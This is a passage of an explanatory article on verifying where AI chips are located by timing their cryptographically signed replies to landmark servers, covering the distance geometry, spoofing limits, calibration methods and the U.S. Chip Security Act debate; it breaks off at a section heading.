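# Locating AI chips by timing their signed replies: accuracy and limits against spoofing

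## How a timed, signed reply limits where a chip can be

Latency-based location verification, also called "delay-based" or "ping-based", is a way to check remotely roughly where a computer chip is. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key that only it holds, and the server measures how long the reply took. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be. Interest in the method centers on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that companies install by the thousand in data centers to train and run AI systems.

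The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but an official who approves a shipment to Malaysia cannot directly see whether the GPUs are still there a year later. The export-control researcher Jacob Feldgoise told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026) that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a user, and that each sale is an opportunity to divert it. Tavenner cites one estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. Feldgoise cautioned that all such totals are very uncertain because investigators know only about the diversion they have detected. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records and trade data to map likely routes, including purchases by universities and transshipment through Southeast Asia.

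Companies used to track chip shipments by sending employees to follow them from the factory and account for every crate, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*. That is expensive, and it stops working once the crates are open. A remote check could continue for the life of the chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that honest owners could also use such a check to show cheaply that they still have their chips, which might spare third countries from broader export bans.

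GPS is accurate to a few meters under good conditions, but its signals often cannot get through data center walls, and a chip's holder can feed the receiver false signals and so make it report a false position. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes one research team that falsified GPS signals for about $200 and another that steered an $80 million yacht off course without its instruments registering the change. Internet addresses are no safer, since the holder can route traffic through an intermediary abroad so that it arrives under the intermediary's address. *Tracking AI Chips*, a 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compared these and other options for verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability, and judged only timing and physical inspection feasible.

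### One exchange, step by step

The timing method starts in the factory. The manufacturer equips each GPU with a private attestation key and certifies the matching public key, so that anyone can check a signature but only that GPU can produce one. The trusted server is known as a landmark. A second paper titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, unsigned and informed by interviews with seven professors, describes how the GPU's host computer fits in. One exchange then runs like this:

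1. The landmark generates a fresh random number, the challenge, sends it over the internet to the host computer and starts its clock.
2. The host's ordinary processor (its CPU) passes the challenge to the GPU. It has to act as messenger because most GPUs cannot run the network side of the protocol themselves.
3. The GPU signs the challenge with its attestation key and returns the signature to the host.
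4. The host forwards the signature to the landmark.
5. The landmark stops its clock when the reply arrives, and only then checks the signature against the certified public key.

A valid signature shows which GPU replied, because no other device has that GPU's key. It also shows that the reply is fresh, because nobody could have prepared it without knowing the random number, and a recording of an old reply would contain the wrong number. Engineers call this number a nonce, and Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, the company's list of the statements in its attestation results, includes one.

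The landmark uses only its own clock to work out how far away the chip can be, so it does not have to trust the chip's clock, which the chip's holder might have altered.

The holder controls the host computer and can run any software on it, but this does not defeat the timing, because the host cannot sign. It has to send the challenge to the GPU and bring the signature back while the clock runs. If the host were next door to the landmark and the GPU were 3,000 km away, a valid reply would still take at least 20 milliseconds. This works only if the timed reply contains the signature. If the landmark timed an ordinary ping and collected a signature separately, it would locate the computer that answered the ping and show only that the GPU exists somewhere.

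Timing signed replies works only while the signing key stays in the chip. With a stolen copy, a computer close to the landmark could sign in the name of a GPU on another continent. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, think an adversary with physical access could extract the key, and they propose identifying each GPU by physical quirks of its hardware instead. In small-scale tests, their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy. James Petrie, a compute security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, points out in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) that Nvidia's key is on the die, and is very small and difficult to remove. A well-funded attacker may still have the tools to do it.

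Parts of this arrangement are already in use. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* mentions a successful demonstration on Nvidia's H100 chips. In Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence monitoring service, a small program on the host sends data to the company, and an attestation service confirms the GPUs cryptographically. Nvidia sells no special hardware for the service. It also uses communications latency to assess whether chips are at authorized sites, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), and covers more than 100,000 data center GPUs. Martin (2026) reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that on November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require the newer cloud companies outside the United States to use the service.

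### From time to distance

Let d be the distance between the landmark and the GPU, and v the speed of the signal. The signal has to cover d twice, so the round trip takes at least 2d/v. Rearranged, with RTT for the round-trip time on the landmark's clock:

distance ≤ speed × RTT / 2

The RTT includes the time the host and GPU spend handling and signing the challenge. The formula counts this time as travel, which makes the limit looser but still correct.

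The upper limit on distance, found by halving the RTT, holds even if the signal takes longer in one direction than the other. Each leg takes at least d/v, so the two together take at least 2d/v. Using half the RTT to estimate the actual distance assumes equal travel times, as the unsigned *Location Verification for AI Chips* acknowledges, and internet routes often differ by direction.

The distance limit depends on the signal's speed. Light in a vacuum covers about 300 km per millisecond, so a chip that replies with an RTT of one millisecond can be at most about 150 km away. No equipment can beat this limit. In glass fiber, which carries most long-distance internet traffic, light covers about 200 km per millisecond, which lowers the limit to about 100 km, but signals can travel faster over a radio or laser link through air or space.

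The assumed signal speed can determine whether a reply rules out a country, as an example from IAPS shows. A Japanese company lawfully runs a chip in Tokyo, and the nearest landmark is in Osaka. Real network measurements put the one-way time at 4.665 milliseconds, an RTT of 9.33. At fiber speed, the chip is within 933 km of Osaka. That circle excludes China but includes part of North Korea, where IAPS considers so quick a connection extremely unlikely. At vacuum speed, the radius grows to about 1,400 km. Shanghai is some 1,360 km from Osaka, so the reply no longer rules out China.

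Assuming that signals travel at the vacuum speed of light gives the stronger guarantee, but it can leave a chip's location unconfirmed, as it does here. Based on some experimentation with real ping times, IAPS thinks this assumption might leave more than half of the chips that really are nearby without a reply quick enough to show it. A landmark in Tokyo would settle this case. Another option is to use past measurements to work out how fast a given network usually carries traffic. The resulting circle, called a calibrated estimate, is smaller but lacks the physical guarantee.

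### Why a slow reply excludes nothing

Indirect cable routes, commercial agreements about how networks hand traffic to one another, and queues at busy points all lengthen a round trip. IAPS traced a route from Moscow to a website in New York that covered 11,050 km, although the direct distance is roughly 7,500 km. The trip can never take less time than light needs, so a quick reply rules out every place beyond its circle. A slow reply could come from a distant chip or from a nearby one on a poor connection.

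If the Japanese company in the Osaka case resells its chip and the new owner runs it in Shanghai, the one-way time rises to 24.24 milliseconds and the circle's radius, even at fiber speed, to 4,848 km. The circle then covers Japan and most of China. The reply does not show that the chip is in China, and its timing is a poor measure of distance, since Shanghai is less than a third as far away as the edge of the circle. The mismatch is starker from Seoul, where IAPS gives an average RTT of about 356 milliseconds to Shanghai and about 349 to Bratislava, which is about nine times farther away.

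If the RTT is long enough, the circle covers the whole planet. Two places on Earth can be at most about 20,000 km apart, and light in a vacuum would make that round trip in roughly 133 milliseconds. An RTT longer than that rules out no location, so neither of the Seoul figures would narrow down where a chip was.

Landmarks repeat the measurement because every reading gives a true upper limit on the chip's distance, and the shortest reading gives the tightest limit. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which names no author, has each landmark take a series of readings, typically 20, and keep the shortest. Averaging them would loosen the limit by including delays from congestion.

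A holder who deliberately delays the replies enlarges the circle, which still contains the chip's true position. Delay can therefore hide a chip, but under this rule it cannot falsely place one inside a permitted country. According to AI Frontiers, a long delay may make the range of possible locations suspiciously broad, which could itself serve as a warning. A shorter delay is harder to tell from an ordinary bad connection.

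### Locating a chip and ruling out a country

A timed reply to one landmark places the chip inside a circle around that landmark, and replies to several landmarks place it in the area where their circles overlap. Suppose landmarks in Paris, Berlin and Milan time the same GPU at 6, 6 and 7.5 milliseconds. At fiber speed the radii are 600, 600 and 750 km. Paris and Berlin are about 880 km apart, so their circles share a lens-shaped area about 320 km wide that runs from the Alps to the North Sea. The Milan circle cuts off the northern end, leaving an area that includes Frankfurt and much of western Germany. At vacuum speed each radius grows by half, but the lens becomes nearly three times as wide, about 920 km.

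With enough landmarks nearby, the common area can be quite small. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports a test on a rented server with Nvidia's B200 chips, timed from 169 probes of RIPE Atlas, a public network of internet measurement devices. The timings placed the server within 44 km of its claimed data center and ruled out all 11 decoy sites. The test used no vendor key, so it is evidence about the geometry but not about signed replies.

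Export enforcement often doesn't need to locate a chip to a city or building. An exclusion test checks only whether the chip could be in a forbidden territory, and a single circle that does not touch the territory is enough to rule that out. IAPS treats the two as separate problems. It sees unresolved difficulties in locating chips in general, but considers the exclusion test probably worth adding to chips as soon as possible. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress that would require location checks on export-controlled chips, does not specify a technique.

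An exclusion test turns the distance formula into a reply deadline:

deadline = 2 × distance from the landmark to the nearest forbidden point / 300 km per millisecond

A signed reply that arrives before the deadline shows that the chip is inside the border. *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location* states a similar rule, but bases the deadline on the distance between the chip and the border. This is safe when the landmark is beside the chip. If the landmark is closer to the border than the chip's claimed site is, the deadline is too late, and a chip across the border could meet it.

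Erich Grunewald, a researcher at IAPS, gave Transformer the example of a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia. If the landmark is in Singapore, the deadline for a reply is about 13 milliseconds, because Hainan, China's southernmost province, begins a little under 2,000 km away. Kuala Lumpur is roughly 300 km from Singapore, so a round trip through fiber takes only about 3 milliseconds, which leaves about 10 for detours and processing. A reply after 12 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,800 km of Singapore. It could have been moved to Thailand or Vietnam and still pass, but it is not in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland.

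The time allowed for a reply shrinks with the distance to the border. Kaliningrad, a Russian exclave, is about 100 km from the Polish city of Gdańsk. A landmark in Gdańsk could rule out Kaliningrad only if the reply arrived within two thirds of a millisecond, including the time the GPU takes to sign it.

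## What supporters, qualified supporters and opponents say

A reply deadline helps enforcement only if someone has a duty to check that chips meet it, and Congress is close to deciding whether to create that duty through the Chip Security Act. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the bill in May 2025, and eight House members from both parties introduced their own version that month, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Most of the debate about timing chips' replies is also about this bill. Some of its supporters think chipmakers could start within months by updating software. Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen of CSET prefer timing to every other remote method but think its faults have received too little attention. The chip industry's main trade group opposes a mandate.

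### What the Chip Security Act would require

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed its version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the main clauses and argues that the law should move faster. Within a year of enactment, the Secretary of Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism must reliably verify whether someone has illegally diverted a chip. Commerce could require only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the Act becomes law. The engineering dispute therefore matters legally, because Commerce could not require timing under this clause if it is not feasible on that day.

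Timing is one of several ways to comply with the bill. Another is periodic on-site audits or inventories at the approved destination. *The Chip Security Act*, a defense of the bill by CAIS Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, also lists certification by a U.S.-headquartered company that keeps secure control of the chips. Commerce would choose among these options. Rehman objects that "periodic" audits need not be surprise visits, so an owner could have time to hide the evidence.

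Commerce would also have a year to write a rule requiring companies to report chips to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), its agency that enforces export controls. Companies would have to report any covered chip whose mechanism fails to confirm, after a reasonable time for checks and repairs, that it hasn't been illegally diverted. They would also have to report signs of tampering or spoofing. CAIS Action Fund describes a lighter duty, under which companies notify the authorities only when they have credible evidence of diversion or tampering. A timed reply that is too slow to rule out China doesn't confirm that a chip hasn't been diverted, so under the committee's wording a company might have to report a chip that never left Kuala Lumpur.

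Stronger mechanisms might not arrive until about four years after enactment, because Commerce would have two years to assess them and up to two more in which it could choose to require them. The May 2025 bill allowed only one year for that assessment and 180 days for the basic mechanisms, and it obliged Commerce to act on the results. Rehman suspects that industry pressure lengthened the deadlines but offers no evidence.

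The Act also limits what Commerce may require. CAIS Action Fund quotes a clause under which the Act may not be read as requiring a mechanism that could hinder what a chip can do, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism." Geofencing here means making a chip stop working outside an approved area. The fund presents the clause as a ban on kill switches, backdoors and spyware, but it is narrower. Commerce could not use the Act to demand a kill switch, but a chipmaker could still add one, and the clause does not mention backdoors or spyware. A separate provision may partly address these. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies' analysis of a draft, reports that the Secretary must ensure that required mechanisms introduce no exploitable vulnerabilities. The draft left out consumer hardware and put off more invasive measures, such as slowing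 a chip down, until after a feasibility study.

The Act is not yet law, but it may be soon. In July, lawmakers moved to put three export-control measures into the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill, and Beijing objected (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott first signaled support for the measures on December 3 (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). The next day, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed, and that congressional leaders might release the defense package within days. Congress has passed the defense bill every year for more than half a century.

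The Chip Security Act would accompany the AI Overwatch Act, which would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act, which would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. Faisal says the Chip Security Act would require "location tracking or inventory monitoring," so even if it passes, timing may remain one of several ways to comply.

Hardly anyone still disputes that smuggling happens, and the disagreement is now about the remedy. In 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion, Transformer reported. But on December 3, 2026, he told Scott's committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026).

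### Start now, with software

In their 2024 IAPS report, Brass and Aarne argue that because chips already contain a signing key, the system needs only landmarks to send timed challenges and software to pass them to the chip. They conclude that a software-only version is feasible in the near future and would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. They concede that timing is much less precise than GPS, but they think it is precise enough for export controls. They would pair it with a central registry of chips, so that regulators could compare where a chip is with where it should be.

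The $1 million price fits a small start better than a worldwide network. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 landmarks near the major data centers, at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. At that rate, $1 million would pay for ten landmarks over four years. Brass and Aarne suggest that chip designers begin by experimenting on chips at particularly high risk of diversion. Even the full network would cost far less than the $1 billion of Nvidia chips that, by the Financial Times' count, secretly reached China in three months. The cost could also be lower than estimated, since the demonstration on Nvidia's H100 chips used rented Google Cloud servers as landmarks.

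Speed is a large part of the appeal, because a firmware update avoids the two to three years that major changes to a chip's design usually take. Petrie, a former firmware engineer at Intel, told AI Frontiers that the update would probably not be much work for Nvidia, and IAPS has estimated that a systematic rollout could take as little as six months. Avellar helped compile the list of methods in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a later IAPS guide for policymakers. Regulators could put those methods in place in about a year, which is also the time the committee's version of the Act allows.

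CAIS Action Fund also argues that location checks would let officials approve sales to trusted partners and still know whether the chips stay where the buyers promised to keep them. Without such checks, it says, officials must either block sales to countries with a smuggling risk, which pushes those countries toward Chinese suppliers, or sell freely, which lets chips leak to China. Six companies told congressional leaders in a letter that they expect the Act to bring faster export approvals and larger deals, according to NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*.

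The fund says that timing can place a chip to within about 50 miles (80 km). Light covers that distance and back in just over half a millisecond, so a single landmark could guarantee that accuracy only if the reply arrived within that time. Several landmarks could achieve it with slower replies, because the chip must be in the area where their circles overlap.

The fund disputes the charge that a location check is a backdoor, saying that the owner would control the software, which would use the same channel that Nvidia's attestation service already uses and would have no access to the chip's work. Critics have compared the Act to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device with a built-in way for law enforcement to read messages. The fund replies that a timing check needs no new hardware and reveals only an approximate position. Operators already record each GPU's power use and temperature,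 which the fund thinks could reveal more, such as when a company is training a model.

Supporters also cite Nvidia, which acknowledged that it could develop a system to send "limited telemetry," including information on location. The fund treats this as an admission that location verification is feasible, but Nvidia admitted less than the fund suggests. A system that transmits a location helps an honest owner keep track of equipment, but an enforcement agency needs one that a dishonest owner cannot fool.

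Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who worked as a particle physicist and has designed computer chips, says Nvidia has gone further in private. In 2025 Foster told Reuters that the tracking technology was readily available and that much of it was already in Nvidia's chips. Independent experts Reuters interviewed agreed. In November 2026 Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives said "yeah, of course we can do this" when they discussed the Act's requirements with him. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) gives the same account and adds that the representatives never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm the story.

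The evidence is therefore one side's recollection of a conversation, and the remark itself is ambiguous. The Act accepts audits and certifications, so Nvidia's staff could have believed that the company could comply without believing that timing would withstand a determined smuggler. The remark is still awkward for the trade association that calls the mechanisms "potentially infeasible," because Nvidia is a member. Foster plans a stricter bill for the new year that would require advanced GPUs to have a license to operate and to have it checked before they could connect. This requirement would be much closer to a kill switch, which Commerce could not demand under the present Act.

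GeoComply sells location checks, has its technology on more than 200 million devices, and could gain customers from a federal mandate. *The Chip Security Act* (2026), its joint paper with the nonprofit American Security Fund, nevertheless describes a case that deserves attention. According to The Information, which the paper cites, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek obtained chips that had been installed in data centers in other countries and had passed inspection there before smugglers dismantled the equipment and shipped it to China. A single inspection could not have caught this, but a daily check might have.

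The paper also notes that the Treasury Department already recommends geolocation data to companies that must avoid serving people in sanctioned countries. The comparison is loose because a bank can refuse a transaction when the customer's location looks wrong, but a smuggled GPU keeps working. GeoComply is also too confident in calling it physically impossible to make a chip appear closer than it is. That guarantee depends on attackers being unable to extract a signing key. GeoComply calls the key "unextractable", but Tee and Happel think an attacker could extract it.

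Support for the Act extends well beyond AI safety groups. In *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Dorsey (2026) calls timing one of the most promising solutions. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, backs all three chip bills. Senator Tom Cotton makes a more modest claim in a March 2026 letter on his office's website, writing that "no tool is foolproof."

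### The best method available, with serious limits

Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen ask how useful an imperfect tool is compared with the alternatives. They require a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, meaning that an official can check the result, the result is close enough to the truth, a smuggler would have trouble faking it, and the official can run the check again later.

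They judged five types of methods against these criteria: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation. Under geolocation, they considered GPS, timing and "topology" methods, which estimate where a chip is from the networks it connects to. Feldgoise told Tavenner that all except physical inspections and timing fell short on security, and some also fell short on verifiability or accuracy. In a simulation, timing was more cost-effective than physical inspections.

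They expect limited benefits from it. A check would flag chips outside their intended locations, which would give BIS leads to investigate and help it write more targeted rules. Smugglers would have to spend resources on evading the check, and some might give up. Feldgoise calls the size of that deterrent effect unknowable, and nobody could measure an improvement without a reliable total for smuggling. He also doesn't expect any form of enforcement to stop smuggling completely. The aim is to find and break up the large rings.

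CSET weighs these gains against a "feasible but non-trivial cost" and "significant shortcomings." Its researchers do not conclude that policymakers should drop the idea, but want them to consider its limits when deciding and to fund physical inspections alongside the timing system to follow up the leads.

If Congress or Commerce goes ahead, they propose a trial period. At first, each responsible company could use any method that met the four criteria, and industry would have time to develop and test its systems. Afterward, BIS could mandate the approach it judged most suitable or keep the flexible rule. The trial would produce the large-scale evidence that the trade associations say is missing. The Act's options resemble the opening stage, except that they include a company's own certification that it still controls its chips, which is not among the methods that passed CSET's test.

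They also want a single body to know where each chip is supposed to be and to verify that it is there, however many times it changes hands. That body could be BIS, the chip designers or trusted third parties. Without it, responsibility for reporting would pass from the distributor to the reseller to the buyer, so whoever diverted a chip would be expected to report it. The committee's version of the Act would let Commerce keep a record of the location and user of every exported advanced chip but would not require it to, as Rehman complains.

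They think a separate, independent operator certified by BIS should own the landmarks and the servers that collect the reports, to avoid a conflict of interest. Nvidia runs its Fleet Intelligence service itself, and CAIS Action Fund considers it a privacy safeguard that companies, rather than agencies, would hold the location data. Yet the fund also quotes David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser at the time, saying that companies "turn a blind eye" to smuggling because it is profitable. If Sacks was right, that is a good reason to prefer an independent operator.

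### "New, untested, and potentially infeasible"

John Neuffer, chief executive of the Semiconductor Industry Association, said on March 3, 2026, that the association's members oppose diversion and comply with export controls but cannot support "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" (SIA, 2026).

The industry wants testing to come before legislation. In July 2025 the association and other industry groups asked the House Foreign Affairs Committee for a "comprehensive technical feasibility and standardization review process," Transformer reported. They warned that the bill could cost too much and still miss its goals. A demonstration with a few H100s and a cooperative owner shows that the messages and signatures work, but it gives little idea how many false alarms the check would raise across hundreds of thousands of chips in data centers of uneven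 quality, and no idea how well it would work against an owner who wants to cheat. Under a mandate, a flaw that an engineer could have fixed in a pilot would affect every exporter at once.

CAIS Action Fund calls the opposing groups' argument a Catch-22, because they oppose deployment and then cite the lack of deployment as evidence against the technology. That charge is weaker now that Nvidia has put its Fleet Intelligence service into wide use without a federal mandate. Nvidia's experience also makes the technology harder to call "new" or "untested", although checking paying customers who have agreed to it shows little about how it would work on smugglers.

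The associations also point out that many data centers are air-gapped, or not connected to the internet, so no landmark can reach a chip inside one. The fund answers that the Act allows audits and certifications in such places. That solves the problem for an honest operator, but the sites that timing cannot cover would need inspectors.

Neuffer also warns about trust in American technology abroad. Dataquest India's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* grants that companies can have good commercial reasons to verify where their chips are, but it objects to a government mandate, which it says would create the impression that Washington is tightening its control over the American AI industry. On this argument, it hardly matters that the software reports only a location, because a foreign buyer who cannot inspect it must rely on an American assurance. After the bill appeared,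 Chinese authorities questioned the security of Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia responded publicly that they contain no kill switches or backdoors. If customers turn to a Chinese supplier such as Huawei, the United States loses the sale and any say over the chips.

The size of this risk depends on what buyers could get elsewhere, and in 2025 Transformer judged Huawei far behind in quality and scale. Both camps want American technology to be the foundation of the world's AI ecosystem, an aim stated at the start of the July 2025 draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025). Supporters think verification would make more sales possible, while opponents think a mandate would drive buyers away.

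Other critics doubt that knowing a chip's location is useful. In *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, Hoefer (2025) points out that a GPU in a Singapore server could be running cloud services for an American company or could belong to a training cluster under an intermediary with ties to China. It would pass the same location check in either case. Hoefer, a government relations strategist in Washington, would prefer enforcement based on who buys chips and how they use them, through stricter vetting of customers, closer oversight of resellers and monitoring of cloud services.

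The Singapore example is sound, because even more accurate timing would not reveal who rents a chip. But the example concerns remote use, which a location check is not meant to detect and which Congress is addressing separately in the AI Overwatch Act. If someone has physically carried a chip to Shenzhen, its location is what an investigator needs to know.

Hoefer also says that people can fairly easily route location pings through proxy networks or disable them. A proxy can falsify the result of an ordinary ping, but it can only add delay to a signed reply. The owner can still easily disable the check by unplugging the network cable. Hoefer's other complaint is that honest companies would spend time and money on false alarms while smugglers found other routes. That complaint has grown stronger since 2025, because the committee's version of the Act requires a report whenever a check fails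 to confirm a chip's status.

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace raised a more political doubt, telling Transformer in 2025 that location verification makes sense only if the U.S. government cares about restricting China's access to chips, and that it might soon stop caring. The government has since allowed some sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, case by case. Congress is moving toward tighter limits, and a ban on Blackwell sales would give smugglers a stronger motive and officials more reason to check where chips are.

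### Where the positions part

Supporters, CSET's researchers and the industry groups give different answers, or different degrees of confidence, on five questions:

1. How closely can a timed reply locate a chip on real networks?
2. How many landmarks would a useful system need, and how near to the chips and to the forbidden borders must they stand?
3. Can Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, and their Blackwell successors sign a challenge quickly enough to meet a reply deadline?
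4. How far could an owner with full control of the host computer and physical access to the GPU make a distant chip look near?
5. What should an enforcement agency conclude from a late or missing reply?

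## How precise the distance estimates are on real networks

Published estimates of how closely timing can locate a computer run from about 10 km to about 1,000 km, the range IAPS gives for delay-based methods in general. The 50 miles (80 km) that CAIS Action Fund cites is near the optimistic end. Networks cause part of the spread, since a well-connected data center answers faster than a badly connected one at the same distance. The rest arises because some figures describe a typical error, others describe the error in a bad case, and only a few describe a limit that no signal could break.

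### Why replies take longer than light needs

In the Osaka example, the Tokyo chip is about 400 km from the landmark. Light in a straight fiber would cover that distance in 2 milliseconds each way, but the measured time was 4.665 milliseconds, more than twice as long. Between Osaka and Shanghai, the measured time was about three and a half times what a straight fiber would need. Because this ratio varies between routes, a landmark can't correct for the extra delay by dividing every measured time by the same number.

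Distance estimates on real networks are imprecise because cables and agreements between networks impose detours that differ from one route to the next. The packets that IAPS traced from Moscow to New York passed through St. Petersburg, Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki before they crossed the Atlantic. The direct distance is 7,500 km each way, so a round trip would take light 50 milliseconds in a vacuum and 75 in straight fiber. The actual 11,050 km route would take about 110 milliseconds, excluding time spent in queues. At vacuum speed, 110 milliseconds would correspond to a radius of about 16,500 km around the landmark, more than twice the true distance.

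Each router along the way also takes time to read and forward each packet. Seoul and Shanghai are only about 870 km apart, so a straight fiber would give an RTT of about 9 milliseconds. IAPS reports an average of 356 milliseconds, about 40 times as much. A roundabout cable route cannot account for all of that, because even if every packet went through Los Angeles in both directions, it would spend only about 200 milliseconds in fiber.

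IAPS does not explain the remainder. The unsigned *Location Verification for AI Chips* lists China's Great Firewall, the state's internet filtering system, and the hierarchical layout of Chinese networks as possible causes of long delays and odd routes. Such delays do little harm to export controls, because a chip in Shanghai that replies slowly fails to show that it is outside China, which is the correct result.

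Delays in permitted countries do more harm, because they keep honest owners from passing. According to the same unsigned paper, providers in places with less developed infrastructure may route even domestic traffic through other countries. A landmark in the chip's own city could then get a reply slow enough to have come from another country.

### What repeated measurements can fix

Keeping the shortest of 20 readings works because queueing delays vary between pings, while the length of the cable and the time a router needs to forward a packet hardly change.

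If each reply had an independent one in ten chance of meeting no queue, at least one of 20 would meet none about 88% of the time. Real readings are less independent, because congestion can last for an hour. The unsigned paper therefore proposes comparing measurements taken over hours or days, and flagging a chip only if a consistent pattern emerges.

Repeating the measurement does not remove the delay caused by a detour. Suppose that a provider in Kuala Lumpur connects to the network of a Singapore landmark only in Hong Kong. Every packet then travels about 5,000 km each way instead of 300, so even the shortest RTT is about 50 milliseconds. Ruling out Hainan from Singapore requires an RTT below about 13 milliseconds. The chip would fail every check, even though it had never moved, until the provider changed its routing or the verifier used a landmark on a network with a better connection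 to the provider.

Using average rather than shortest readings can also make the physical bound look less useful than it is. The ping times in the IAPS example are averages. Light in a vacuum needs about 9.07 milliseconds for the round trip between Osaka and Shanghai, and the average RTT to the Tokyo chip was 9.33 milliseconds. That average was about a quarter of a millisecond too long to rule out Shanghai, but the shortest of 20 readings might well have been short enough.

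### From fixed speeds to calibrated curves

Researchers were locating computers by delay long before anyone proposed tracking AI chips. Much of the work aimed to check where cloud companies store their customers' data, or to show internet users local advertising. In 2004 Gueye, Ziviani, Crovella and Fdida published constraint-based geolocation, in which landmarks first learn how fast their own surroundings are:

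1. The landmarks time one another. Their positions are known, so each landmark collects a list of pairs, each with a delay and the true distance that goes with it.
2. Each landmark plots its pairs and draws a straight line that no pair exceeds and that otherwise lies as close to them as possible. The line gives the greatest distance to expect for any delay.
3. Every landmark times the target, reads a distance off its own line and uses it as the radius of its circle. The circles are then overlapped as usual.

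The first two steps are the calibration. A system can skip them and use one fixed speed, as the Paris, Berlin and Milan landmarks did earlier.

Octant, a later method from 2007, also uses delay to estimate a minimum distance, so each circle becomes a ring. This helps locate an ordinary web server, but it is unreliable for locating smuggled chips. The holder can delay a reply, so a slow reply does not show that the chip is beyond the minimum distance.

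In *BFT-PoLoc*, Sheng, Sevani and colleagues (2024) kept only the upper limit and replaced the straight line with a curve that follows the data more closely. The curve connects each new greatest distance as the delay increases, so it never falls. They built their system at Witness Chain, a blockchain company, to check that the computers in a decentralized network are where their owners claim.

Suppose a landmark has recorded distances of 500 km at a delay of 10 milliseconds, 1,300 km at 20, 900 km at 25 and 1,600 km at 40. The curve rises from 500 to 1,300 km and then to 1,600 km. It skips the 900 km point because a slower reply must not produce a tighter limit. A new reading of 30 milliseconds is halfway between 20 and 40, so the limit is 1,450 km. The same reading would give a limit of 3,000 km at fiber speed and 4,500 km at vacuum speed. These invented numbers are close to real ones. In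 the data Sheng and colleagues collected, a delay of 30 milliseconds corresponded to distances from about 400 to about 1,500 km.

A curve of this kind depends on which computers the landmark timed. Sheng and colleagues first calibrated with servers up to 2,000 km away, the slowest of which answered in about 65 milliseconds. They then noticed that some servers beyond 2,000 km also answered within 65 milliseconds. A curve built without those servers would have placed them too close, so they added every server that answered in under 65 milliseconds, including some as far away as 3,500 km.

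In its basic form, their curve passes through the outermost pairs, so none of the calibration data lies beyond it. *Location Verification for AI Chips* adapts the idea to GPUs with a looser curve that about 95% of the observed pairs fall below. This keeps a few outliers from enlarging every circle, but about one known pair in 20 already breaks the limit. The risk of excluding the chip's true location grows when a system relies on the overlap of many circles. If ten landmarks each had an independent 5% chance of drawing a circle that left the chip out, at least one would do so about 40% of the time. The errors would not be independent, since a chip with an unusually fast connection would break several limits at once, but the system still needs a rule for circles that share no common area. Sheng and colleagues discard a set share of the tightest limits in every direction to protect against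 dishonest landmarks, which would also help when an honest landmark's curve was wrong.

Their system starts from the place where a computer claims to be and works out how far from there it could really be. They call the answer the uncertainty. Let d be the distance from a landmark to the claimed site, L the limit that the landmark's curve gives, and φ the angle between the direction being checked and the direction that leads straight away from the landmark. The computer could then be off by at most

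R = √(L² − d² sin² φ) − d cos φ

If the landmark is 300 km west of the claimed site and the limit is 500 km, the computer could be up to 200 km east of the site, 800 km west of it, or 400 km to the north or south. A second landmark, 300 km east of the site and with the same limit, reduces the western distance to 200 km. The system keeps the smallest distance from the site in each direction and reports the largest of these. In this example it reports 400 km, because both landmarks allow that distance to the north and south.

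An export-control check could use the R for each direction instead of the maximum. If the 400 km to the north were open sea and the forbidden border were 300 km to the east, the chip would pass.

### What the tests measured

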